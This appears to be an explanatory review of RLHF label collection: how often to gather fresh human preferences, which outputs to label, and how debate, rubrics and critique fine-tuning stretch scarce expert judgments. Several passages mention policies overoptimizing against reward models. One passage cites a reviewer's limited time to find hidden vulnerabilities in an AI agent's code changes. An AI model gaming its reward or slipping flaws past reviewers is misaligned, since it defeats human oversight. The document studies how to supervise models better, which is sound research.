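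*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected fresh labels about once a week. In an experiment that shows why, Anthropic split its existing labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one while also scoring it with the other. The two reward models agreed up to about 150,000 policy samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores. Each half had about 70,000 comparisons, so the scores began to diverge at around two samples per label. True quality could have stopped rising earlier, since two reward models trained on similar data may share errors.

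In the weekly rounds, Anthropic put its best policies into a chat interface, where workers picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy instead of training the last one further. Pooling labels and restarting the policy also worked best in later experiments by Wolf and colleagues. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so Anthropic offered workers several policies at once, from different weeks and points in training.

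About five weeks of online collection produced 22,000 comparisons, or roughly 4,400 a week. Anthropic already had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from its starting model and 52,000 from best-of-n sampling, usually with 16 candidates. The online comparisons made up 19% of the total, close to the share in OpenAI's summarization data.

Workers clearly preferred the policies trained with the online labels, but those policies also had more data and better training settings. To rule out these explanations, Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy's comparisons all came from the starting model, while the other's included about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, as shown in a chart of Elo scores.

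This is good evidence that labels on improved responses are more useful than the same number of labels on the starting model's responses. It is weaker evidence for weekly collection, because best-of-n responses made up a third of the mixture and no comparison run included the best-of-n labels without the online ones. The researchers also think their workers probably improved during the project, in which case later labels would have been better regardless of the collection schedule.

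Fresh labels also became harder to learn from. The final reward model agreed with workers on 74% of test comparisons from the starting model, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling and 67% of the online comparisons. As the policy improves, workers more often compare two good responses, and the differences between the responses become smaller.

All the online labels concerned helpfulness, although harmlessness was where the existing labels no longer covered the policy's behavior well. The policy's responses to harmful requests already scored near the top of the range in the labeled data, and some earlier policies had urged users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure. More labels of the same type, however well timed, would not have fixed this, because the problem was the question that overseers answered. Workers on the harmlessness task chose the more harmful response at each turn, so the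 conversations almost never showed a thoughtful way to handle a harmful request.

### The vendor's calendar

Neither OpenAI's experiment nor Anthropic's varied the interval between batches. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of deployment, labeling and retraining for an agent that built towers on request, starting with 55,000 episodes of interaction with people. It leaves open how best to interleave training and interaction.

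The interval between label collections often depends on the labeling company's schedule. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, buyers must book specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming weeks in advance. A team that decides it wants its labels later often can't postpone them, because the company has already assigned its workers to other projects.

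A typical contract runs for about six weeks, with a delivery every week. In the first weeks, the buyer and the vendor discover what the instructions left unclear, and the buyer usually has to discard more of the data than later. Teams hope to see the labels improve their model by the fourth or fifth week.

How fresh the labels are depends on the buyer's speed. If a team needs one week to retrain the reward model on a delivery and train a new policy, overseers judge the starting policy for the first two weeks. From the third week, they judge policies trained on all but the most recent delivery. If the team needs three weeks, the first four of the six deliveries contain labels on the starting policy. The slower team pays the same price for the same number of labels, but only two of its deliveries cover an updated policy.

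Lambert warns that labels can become outdated and be wasted if the team cannot use them immediately in a working pipeline. Teams buying preference data for the first time are especially at risk. They may reach the last weeks of their contract without any improvement and still have to send overseers responses from a model they don't trust.

### Intervals in recent projects

Meta's CharacterFlywheel is the clearest recent example of a production schedule. Nie and colleagues list four batches of labels for late 2024, spaced 25, 31 and 41 days apart. Meta released eight post-launch versions roughly once a month, and each had a week-long A/B test, which makes a weekly cycle difficult for this type of product. Llama 2's labels, by contrast, arrived in weekly batches.

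Automatic labels avoid the problem of scheduling people. *CAFE* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter search agent that also acts as its own critic. Training alternates 100 steps of reinforcement learning with one update on preference pairs, five times in total, to keep the critic's feedback in line with the changing policy. The run takes about two days, so an update comes roughly every ten hours, too often for a vendor that delivers weekly. The method extracts the pairs from the agent's own attempts, so they add no human judgment.

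### Waiting for a measured decline

A fixed interval is wasteful when the policy has barely changed and too long when it has changed quickly. *A-RSI* (2026), a method for training models on text and images, instead uses the policy's results to decide when to refresh its pool of training tasks. The same logic applies to labels. The algorithm tracks the share of correct answers and the number of useful prompts, which are those for which the policy's responses still receive different scores. The policy learns nothing from prompts whose responses all score the same. The algorithm replaces the pool when the number of useful prompts falls below a set fraction of its earlier level, or when accuracy has risen by a set amount. Otherwise it keeps the pool and checks again later.

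The natural trigger for collecting fresh labels would be a drop in the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons. Checking this takes few labels. If a reward model agrees with overseers about 70% of the time, 340 comparisons measure its accuracy with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Only 100 would be enough to detect the 15-point drop that Meta saw on static labels between September and October 2024. OpenAI's 2019 system continually collected comparisons on the current policy, which could have been used for this check, but it retrained whenever enough labels had arrived, regardless of accuracy.

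If overseers are unavailable for three weeks after the alarm, the team must either stop training or continue with a reward model it knows is failing. One solution is to book overseers for regular hours and use the measurements to choose what they label.

Meta works in a similar way. Its batches arrive about once a month, and when a type of failure becomes more common, Meta changes what annotators work on in the next batch. For example, the model often answered Hindi prompts in English, and the reward model was biased toward English responses to them. The team collected extra comparisons to correct the bias and added examples of the failures to other stages of training. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%, though Nie and colleagues don't separate the effect of the new labels from that of the other changes.

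## Updating after every batch and choosing which outputs to label

When labels arrive weekly, the reward model falls several days behind the policy it scores. Asghari and colleagues instead updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. They also selected which two responses to compare instead of picking them at random. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their policy matched one trained conventionally on 200,000. A simulator supplied every label instantly and for free, so the experiment leaves out the delays of human labeling.

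### Four algorithms compared

The team tested four algorithms on the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and the same 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt.

| Algorithm | Labels collected before the policy being labeled changes | Responses compared | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | All | Two samples from the starting policy | Fitted once |
| Periodic | 25,600 (400 batches of 64) | Two samples from the latest policy | Refitted from the beginning on all labels so far |
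| Online | 64 | Two of 16 samples from the current policy, at random | Adjusted after each batch |
| Information-directed | 64 | The two of 16 samples whose comparison the reward model is least sure about | Adjusted after each batch |

The periodic algorithm works like Anthropic's weekly rounds. Shorter periods give better results, but every period adds a full training run for both the reward model and the policy.

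The two online algorithms avoid this drawback by continuing from the current models. That has its own risk, since Wolf and colleagues got their worst results when they continued from an overoptimized policy.

### One online step

Each step of the online algorithm uses 64 prompts. The current policy writes 16 responses to each, and the simulator compares two of the 16, chosen at random. The algorithm then adjusts the reward model once, using these 64 labels.

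Next, the adjusted reward model scores all 16 responses to each prompt. For each prompt, the algorithm takes the pair that the simulator compared and the pair with the highest and lowest scores. It uses each pair in both orders, so that each response is once the one whose probability changes. These pairs give the first policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters.

The second policy gradient needs no labels. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest, again in both orders, and then updates the policy a second time.

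For an ordered pair of responses Y and Y′, the strength of the push on Y is

$$p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where p is the reward model's probability that the judge prefers Y, and ε is a small positive number that the researchers call an affirmative nudge. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions. All four algorithms use this penalty, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

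### The nudge that prevents collapse

Without the nudge, the online policy improved for a while and then got much worse. Going back to an earlier version or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse, but the resulting policies were worse than those trained with the nudge.

Suppose the reward model gives Y a 70% chance of beating Y′. With ε = 0, the push is +0.2 on Y and −0.2 on Y′. With ε = 0.05, for example, the pushes are +0.25 and −0.15, so the update strengthens the better response more than it weakens the worse one.

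Asghari and colleagues support the nudge with training curves rather than a theoretical derivation. One likely explanation is that training can lower a response's log-probability without limit, and the lost probability goes to other text, including text the reward model has never scored. With the nudge, the two pushes add up to a positive number, which helps keep the policy near responses it actually produces.

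### Labeling the pair with the most disagreement

The information-directed algorithm follows the same steps but chooses which pair to label, using an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty.

The researchers gave the reward model 100 extra heads, small output networks that each produce a score. Each head combines a network that keeps its random initial weights with another that learns from the labels. Training makes the heads' scores similar on responses like those already labeled, but the random networks keep the scores different on unfamiliar responses. The extra heads increase the model's size by well under 5%.

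Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that the judge will prefer the first response, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair with the largest variance in these predictions:

$$\arg\max_{Y,\,Y'} \operatorname{Var}_{z}\left[p_z(Y \succ Y')\right]$$

where z runs over the 100 heads. A small example has three heads and three responses. Every head scores A at 0 and C at −3, but the heads score B at 2, 0 and −2.

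| Pair | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.097 |
| A preferred to C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B preferred to C | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.013 |

The algorithm requests a label comparing A and B. B's score is just as uncertain in the comparison with C, but B will probably win that comparison, so a label would add little information. If the judge prefers A to B, head 1 receives the largest correction because it had assigned only a 12% probability to that outcome.

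The rule also avoids comparisons that are hard to predict but on which the heads agree. If a fourth response had the same score as A under every head, each head would predict 0.5 and the variance would be zero. Labeling that pair wouldn't help decide which head is right.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a remark about water intake as positive or negative. Disagreement was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and highest for "positive" and "Neutral."

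### What the tenfold saving includes

The figures of 20,000 and 200,000 labels compare the complete information-directed algorithm with offline training, so the reduction combines the effects of fresh labels, extra responses per prompt, the nudge and the choice of pairs. The online algorithm is a better baseline for testing pair selection because it labels random pairs. The information-directed algorithm outperformed it while also using a larger main head, but the researchers found that a larger head did not help the other algorithms.

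After 20,000 labels, the periodic algorithm is still in its first period, labeling outputs from the starting policy. By then, the information-directed algorithm has updated its models about 310 times.

The information-directed algorithm generates 32 responses per label, while the offline algorithm generates four (two for the comparison and two for updating the policy). However, 20,000 labels with the information-directed algorithm took about 640,000 responses in total, fewer than the roughly 800,000 in an offline run with 200,000 labels.

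The simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, made the task easier than learning from human overseers. It sampled each choice from the Bradley-Terry model, which the trained reward models also assume. Human overseers disagree with one another, get tired and may find the most uncertain pairs the hardest to judge. The simulator also measured the final win rates, so the experiment shows how efficiently a policy can learn one judge's preferences but did not test whether people would like the result.

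Human labeling would also slow the algorithm down. If 64 people each spent five minutes on one comparison per batch, 310 batches would take each person about 26 hours, spread over 310 separate requests. With a vendor that delivers once a week, they would take about six years. A real project would need larger batches, and the experiment does not show how much of the saving would remain with them.

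### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would match offline training on 1 billion labels with only 1 million. They fitted the following curve to each algorithm's win rate against the starting policy:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted constants. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels that match n information-directed ones. The saving grows as n raised to the power b₁/b₀ − 1, where b₁ is the value of b for the information-directed curve and b₀ is the value for the offline curve.

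A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold saving at 1 million imply that b₁ is about 2.2 times b₀. Small errors in this ratio greatly change the projected saving. Starting from the same tenfold saving at 20,000 labels, the projected saving at 1 million would be about 230-fold with a ratio of 1.8 and about 3,500-fold with a ratio of 2.5.

The offline curve ends at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends it by a factor of 5,000. The experiments did reach 200,000 information-directed labels, but even there the implied saving of about 150-fold depends on how offline training would perform with 30 million labels.

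The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. If offline training levels off below that, no number of offline labels would match the better policy, and the saving would have no finite value. Many developers already collect labels in rounds, and the saving would be smaller if their method were the baseline. The tenfold saving was measured in one simulated setup, while the thousandfold saving depends mainly on the shape of the fitted curves.

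### Asking only when the answer could matter

The DeepMind algorithm requests a label for every prompt in a labeled batch, even when its heads agree on all 120 pairs. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) analyze a method that skips unnecessary labels and prove a limit on how many it needs.

The method starts with a set of possible reward functions and one output from a random policy, which serves as a fixed baseline. When reinforcement learning needs a reward for a new output, the method uses each remaining function to calculate how much better that output is than the baseline. If the results are close enough together, the method uses any of them. Otherwise, overseers compare the two outputs many times, and the method converts the share of wins into a reward gap and discards the functions that don't fit it.

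Suppose the method tolerates a spread of 0.2. It requests no labels if the remaining functions all give a gap between 1.9 and 2.0, but it does request them if the gaps range from 0.5 to 2.5. If overseers then prefer the new output 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives a gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0, and the method will probably rule out the functions that give a gap near 2.5.

With high probability, the number of comparisons is at most

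$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2}\right)$$

The notation Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The eluder dimension d measures the complexity of the set of possible reward functions. It is the length of the longest sequence of outputs in which two functions can nearly agree on all the earlier outputs and still disagree on the next. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, d is roughly the number of features. The tolerance g(ε) is the largest reward error at which the reinforcement learning algorithm still finds a policy within ε of the best one.

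The slope α is the smallest rate at which the preference probability changes with the reward gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it is about 0.105 if gaps never exceed 2, but only 0.0066 if they can reach 5. Allowing the larger gaps raises the limit about 250-fold, because overseers almost always choose the same side when the gap is large, which makes its exact size hard to infer from their answers.

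One factor of d in the formula comes from the number of outputs that trigger questions, which is roughly d. The other comes from the number of repetitions per output, which is proportional to d/(α²g(ε)²).

The formula does not include the number of policy samples, so two algorithms that tolerate the same reward error have the same limit on labels, even if one needs ten times as many samples as the other. A developer who wants a better final policy usually needs a smaller g(ε), and therefore more labels.

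The number of labels can be large even though it does not depend on the number of samples. For a simple environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, dividing the paper's limit on comparisons by its limit on episodes gives SA/(α²H) comparisons per episode. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.1, that is 500, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Wang and colleagues assume that the true reward function is among those considered and that the link between reward gaps and preference probabilities is known. They prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the link is unknown or if overseers always choose the better output. In the second case, comparisons show the order of the outputs but not how much better one is than another, which matters when choosing between a safe outcome and a gamble.

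The method also relies on independent answers to the same question. One overseer who sees the same pair 50 times will remember the first answer, so a developer would need many overseers with the same underlying preferences.

For large language models, the limit is too loose to help a developer plan how many labels to buy. Llama-3-8B's last layer has 4,096 features, so even for a simple weighted sum of them, d² is about 17 million before dividing by α² and g(ε)². The theorem still supports requesting labels only where plausible reward functions disagree.

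### Updating the reward model without starting over

Changing the reward model after every batch is practical only if each change takes little compute. With 200,000 labels in batches of 64, refitting on all the labels so far after each batch would mean processing about 313 million labels in total, or more than 1,500 for each label collected. The DeepMind algorithm avoids this by making one adjustment per batch instead of refitting the model.

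In *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) developed an incremental method with theoretical guarantees that processes each label once and then discards it. The method keeps the current estimate and a running record of how much information the labels have provided about each combination of features. Its total computing time grows in proportion to the number of labels, whereas the total for repeated refitting grows slightly faster than the square of that number.

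The researchers tested the method with features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6,400 labels from a public preference dataset. They also tested a rule that picks the comparisons whose features earlier labels covered least.

| Updates | Choice of comparisons | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Random | 69.5% | 4,876 seconds |
| Conventional | Selected | 69.8% | 4,982 seconds |
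| Incremental | Random | 69.0% | 1,456 seconds |
| Incremental | Selected | 70.4% | 1,489 seconds |

Incremental updates cut training time by about 70%. Selecting comparisons added 1.5 points with incremental updates but only 0.3 with conventional updates, a difference within the variation between runs.

Li and colleagues report that training on the selected labels matched ordinary training with 21% of the data. However, training on 6,400 random labels came within 1.5 points of the best result, so much of this saving was possible because the additional labels contributed little.

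The guarantees hold only if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. A full reward model also changes its features during training, so a summary of discarded labels would refer to features that no longer exist.

### Pairs that help a reward model and pairs that help a policy

Uncertain predictions, which the DeepMind rule selects for, do not always need labels. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) consider a reward model that only has to predict which response is better. Suppose the model puts one pair's reward gap between 0.5 and 2.5, and another's between −0.2 and 0.4. The first pair's range is wider, but every value in it favors the same response. The second pair needs the label because its range includes zero, so either response could be better.

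Zhao and Jun turn this idea into a selection method in which the number of labels needed depends on how close the actual comparisons are. On real preference datasets, it produced more accurate reward models than earlier selection methods. However, it favors close comparisons, on which Meta's reward model for Llama 2 matched annotators' choices barely more often than chance.

Experiments that train a policy directly on comparisons suggest the opposite. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without a separate reward model, by raising the policy's probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested selection rules for both reward-model training and DPO. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, a rule selected two of them, and an AI judge chose the preferred one. The table shows improvements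 over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

| Selection rule | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Pair with the most uncertain preference (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Pair with a large predicted quality gap, drawn with some randomness (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Pair with the largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
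| Always a 32-billion- and a 0.6-billion-parameter model, with the larger preferred | +0.137 | +0.100 |

InfoMax, the selection method closest to DeepMind's rule, produced worse DPO results than random selection, and its advantage for reward models was just below the 0.02 that the researchers consider meaningful. Pairs with large quality gaps worked better for both uses. For DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs beat 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset, a saving of only about a third.

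The DPO result provides little evidence about saving human judgment, because the best rule in the table used no judge and treated the larger model's answer as better. A pool of 30 models of very different sizes also has larger quality gaps than 16 responses from one policy.

### Choosing pairs in advance

Most of these methods need the answers to earlier questions before they can choose the next ones. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, select all the pairs before labeling starts, which suits a vendor that delivers in large batches. They generate many responses per prompt and send only the most useful pairs to overseers.

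For DPO, they prove that the shortfall from the best possible policy is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\left(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\right)$$

Here n is the number of labels, the matrix I measures how strongly errors in each parameter direction affect the policy, and Σ_D measures how much information the selected comparisons provide about each direction. The trace, tr, is the sum of the resulting matrix's diagonal entries.

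Suppose there are two independent directions, and errors in the first matter nine times as much as errors in the second. If half the labels go to each direction, the trace is 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20. If three quarters go to the first, it is 9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16. The second allocation therefore reaches the same quality with 20% fewer labels.

The ideal allocation depends on the best policy, which is unknown, so Han and colleagues calculate it from the starting policy instead. The guarantee weakens as the best policy gets further from the starting one. In one experiment, they selected 175 comparisons of movie-review continuations, with eight candidate responses per prompt. The resulting policies produced more positive sentiment at a given KL divergence than policies trained on arbitrary pairs. In another, they selected 50% or 60% of a pool of 160,800 existing comparisons, and again got better policies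 than with arbitrary sets of the same size. Neither result shows how many arbitrarily selected labels would be needed to produce equally good policies.

### When the best response never appears

Choosing which outputs to label cannot help if the policy almost never writes the best kind of response. Some algorithms therefore add a bonus for responses whose reward is uncertain but might be high. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how one such algorithm can keep making useless comparisons.

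In their example, one response has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. If the first comparison is between the two bad responses, it remains uncertain how either compares with the good one. The bonus rewards this uncertainty, so the policy keeps producing the bad responses, and further comparisons between them never resolve it. There is at least a 16% chance that this lasts for at least e^(r/β)/2 rounds, where r is the algorithm's upper bound on the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. For r = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

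One proposed method compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so that each label measures the change from the latest update. The accompanying proof covers a simplified setting with no prompts and a fixed list of responses.

Exploration bonuses can also fail to encourage new responses. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that a common version has no effect on the trained policy under the usual KL penalty. Under several related penalties, it favors responses that the starting model already writes often. The paper's corrected bonus encourages rare responses and generally improved results in experiments with language models.

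### Random selection as a baseline

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result. They trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses. They first selected the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the response pairs with the largest reward gap implied by the policy's own probabilities. The selected pairs gave little or no improvement in win rate over random pairs, and with one AI judge they did worse.

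Choosing which outputs to label, rather than picking them at random, did make some runs more stable. When Oh and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless, random selection sometimes caused a collapse in general ability. In one setup, average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points when pairs were picked at random but stayed level when they were chosen. The difference was much smaller for stronger starting models.

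These findings do not directly contradict DeepMind's, because the experiments tested only one selection rule and had no separate reward model whose uncertainty could guide selection. They show that newly generated responses can be informative enough for random selection to work well. Ye and Benton also found no advantage over random selection in a small study that used an AI model in place of the expert.

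In the DPO experiments, selecting which outputs to label made each cycle of labeling and updating about 20 times slower. If a cycle with randomly chosen outputs took one minute, selection would add 19 minutes. That is a long delay when an AI judge labels an output in seconds, but a minor one when an expert needs two hours per label. Even with expert labels, selection is worth using only if it reduces the number needed. A developer can check this by labeling a random set of the same size and comparing the resulting policies.

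## Making scarce expert judgments go further

When each judgment takes an expert an hour, even a well-chosen set of comparisons may be too small to train a conventional reward model. Developers can try to make each judgment quicker or learn more from it, and so far the evidence is better for the second approach.

### How long assisted judgments take

In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts compared finished work from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Evaluators for the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI agents on remote-work projects, had at most 30 minutes to compare two deliverables. They could work that fast because the AI's work often had glaring errors, and the researchers expect evaluation to take longer as the work improves.

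Debates, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers, are quicker to judge. Human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) took about 11 minutes per debate. In a pilot for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the better judges needed a median of 73 seconds for the opening arguments and 56 seconds for the rebuttals. Instructions and practice add to these times. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) planned a 15-minute session for each participant, which produced one judgment.

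With 1,000 overseer hours and 1 million policy samples, 11-minute debates would yield about 5,450 labels, or one for every 183 samples. Hour-long comparisons would yield 1,000 labels, or one for every 1,000 samples.

AI assistance often makes judging slower. Reviewers of AI-made video ads in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) took a median of 4.1 minutes per ad when they could see faults flagged by AI judges, and 2.9 minutes when they couldn't. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), every form of assistance lengthened the task, plain search results most of all. Annotators for *PlaylistEval* (2026) still had median times of 7 to 11 minutes per judgment on long videos after a model had found the key moments.

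Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, found that people answered Chinese reading questions faster and more accurately when they read two earlier answers and two critiques of those answers. They took 10.3 minutes and got 84% right, compared with 17.8 minutes and 72% for people who worked from scratch. But other people had written those answers and critiques, so the total human effort was larger. When an AI model wrote the answers and critiques for harder mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 44% to 70%, but the time fell only from 23 to 21 minutes.

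The main benefit of assistance is therefore better labels. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not help. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time with debates between people, compared with 74% with a single adviser. In a third of their mistakes, the judges had ended the debate too early.

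Expert judges may not need to read every part of a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that one independent critique gave most of the benefit of a debate, and that rebuttals made no measurable difference. The judges in that study were AI models, so human judges might still need the rebuttals.

### A time budget for each judgment

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to judge very capable AI systems. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues that having too many actions to judge is a more important difficulty in practice than having actions too subtle for anyone to understand.

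Suppose an AI agent submits a change to a large program. A reviewer with a week could read the agent's full record, study the surrounding code and probably find a hidden vulnerability. With thousands of such changes, the developer has to decide how much time reviewers give each one, and that time determines how subtle a flaw they can catch. Shlegeris sees debate and similar aids as ways to get better judgments from the same amount of human time, or equally good ones from less.

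Labels can also arrive too late, even when there are enough of them. Shlegeris distinguishes this latency problem from low throughput because delayed labels make online training less effective. Hiring more experts can raise throughput, but each careful review takes just as long.

He also suggests that if larger models learn from fewer examples, it may be best to train them on far fewer labels and spend far more on each. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested this trade-off on language models that learned to classify answers as right or wrong. They priced a correct label at one unit of a fictitious currency and an unreliable label from a small model at a tenth of that.

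With a budget of up to 64 units, buying only unreliable labels worked best. With 256 to 512 units, a mixture worked best, and from about 1,000 units nearly all the money should go to correct labels. On a multi-subject exam, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while 256 were enough to bring out most of a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence that larger models need fewer labels.

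Their classifiers had to be accurate only on a fixed set of questions, but a reward model has the harder task of also staying accurate while a policy trains against it.

### Two tasks with stand-in experts

Ye and Benton ran that test with a strong Claude model in place of the human expert. This let them measure an upper bound by training a policy directly on roughly 100,000 expert scores, more than any group of human experts could realistically provide. The policy and the reward model were weaker than the expert, as they might be in a real project with human specialists.

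| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a 1,000-word story on a suggested topic | Write a 1,000-word plan for the first experiment on an AI alignment research proposal |
| Policy and starting reward model | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Stand-in expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Training prompts | 500 | About 300 |
| Test prompts | 150 | 60 |
| Gain from training directly on expert scores | 39 points | 18 points |

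For each response it judged, the expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100. Here, a label means the critique and score together. The reward model was generative, so it also wrote an assessment before scoring.

The researchers measured each method by the performance gap recovered, the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

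Each S is an average expert score on the test prompts. Recovering 35% of the gap means a gain of about 14 points for stories and 6 for research plans. The ceiling is somewhat arbitrary because the policy's responses lost variety in longer training and the researchers chose by hand when to stop.

For comparison, the researchers gave the untrained reward model the same grading instructions as the expert. Training the policy against it recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans before the expert's scores began to fall. A second baseline kept the policy's parameters fixed and used expert feedback to rewrite its task instructions. It recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% for plans.

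### Rewriting the reward model's instructions

Better instructions can improve a generative reward model without any training. Ye and Benton had a strong model read ten responses with the expert's critiques, compare the critiques with the reward model's assessments, and write a rubric (a list of criteria with guidance on scoring). For stories, they produced 20 candidate rubrics, tested them on 800 responses that the expert had scored, and combined the best three.

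The policy then trained for 50 updates, after which the expert scored 100 new responses. If the expert's average score had dropped significantly, the researchers collected fresh labels and wrote new rubrics. Otherwise, training continued for another 50 updates.

Most of the labels went into monitoring. Each rubric used only ten labels, while choosing among the candidates took 800 and each check took another 100. Frequent checks were necessary because overoptimization could begin at quite different points in similar runs and was hard to reverse.

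For stories, four rounds with about 3,000 labels recovered up to 35% of the gap, using roughly one-fiftieth as many labels as direct training. Almost all the improvement came in the first round. After the policy had trained against one set of rubrics, new rubrics usually could not restore the original agreement with the expert, and the reward model's scores were often already close to their maximum.

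For research plans, rubrics recovered about 35% with a thirtieth as many labels as direct training. The original instructions recovered 39%, so the rubrics added nothing for the stronger model.

Showing the reward model five complete expert assessments as examples worked worse than using rubrics, even when the model initially agreed well with the expert. Using separate examples for each story topic reached about 35% but took around 5,000 labels. The same approach brought no improvement for research plans.

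### Fine-tuning on the expert's critiques

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained the reward model to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores for the starting policy's responses. After a fixed number of policy updates, they collected critiques of the current policy's responses, fine-tuned the reward model again and continued training that policy.

| Task and setting | Labels before training | Policy updates per round | New labels per round | New labels per policy update | Gap recovered |
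|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 12.5 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 9 | About 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 3 | About 80% |
| Research plans, heavy | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 12 | 100% |
| Research plans, light | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 6 | 100% |

Each policy update in the story runs used 64 policy samples, so training directly on expert scores took 64 labels per update. In the ultra-light setting, the policy generated 32,000 samples between refreshes, or about 21 for each new label. Overall, ultra-light training used about one-twentieth as many labels as direct training, and heavy training used about a third as many. For research plans, one-tenth as many labels were enough to recover the whole gap.

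The large first batch was necessary because fine-tuning on a small number of critiques reduced the reward model's agreement with the expert. More labels and several passes over them reversed the drop. A team with only a few hundred expert critiques might therefore do better not to fine-tune the reward model.

The later rounds made the reward model more robust. When the researchers trained new story policies from the original starting point, the second- and third-round reward models recovered the full gap, but the first-round model did not. All three models matched the expert's judgments about equally well near the starting policy. The difference appeared after several hundred updates, on responses for which the first-round model's training data contained no expert judgments.

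An earlier experiment also suggests that scarce labels help more when used to train a reward model than when used to train the policy directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, used 1,700 judgments from a GPT model to train a weak evaluator, which then labeled about nine times as many response pairs. Training a policy on those pairs raised its scores on two benchmarks by over 1%, compared with less than 0.1% from training it directly on the 1,700 judgments.

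### Why critiques worked better than scores

Ye and Benton also trained a reward model on the expert's story scores alone, using as many labels as in the heavy setting. The policy overoptimized against it within 200 updates in every round, whereas the reward model trained on full critiques lasted through rounds of 800 updates. New scores restored the scores-only model's agreement with the expert each time, but that agreement soon collapsed again.

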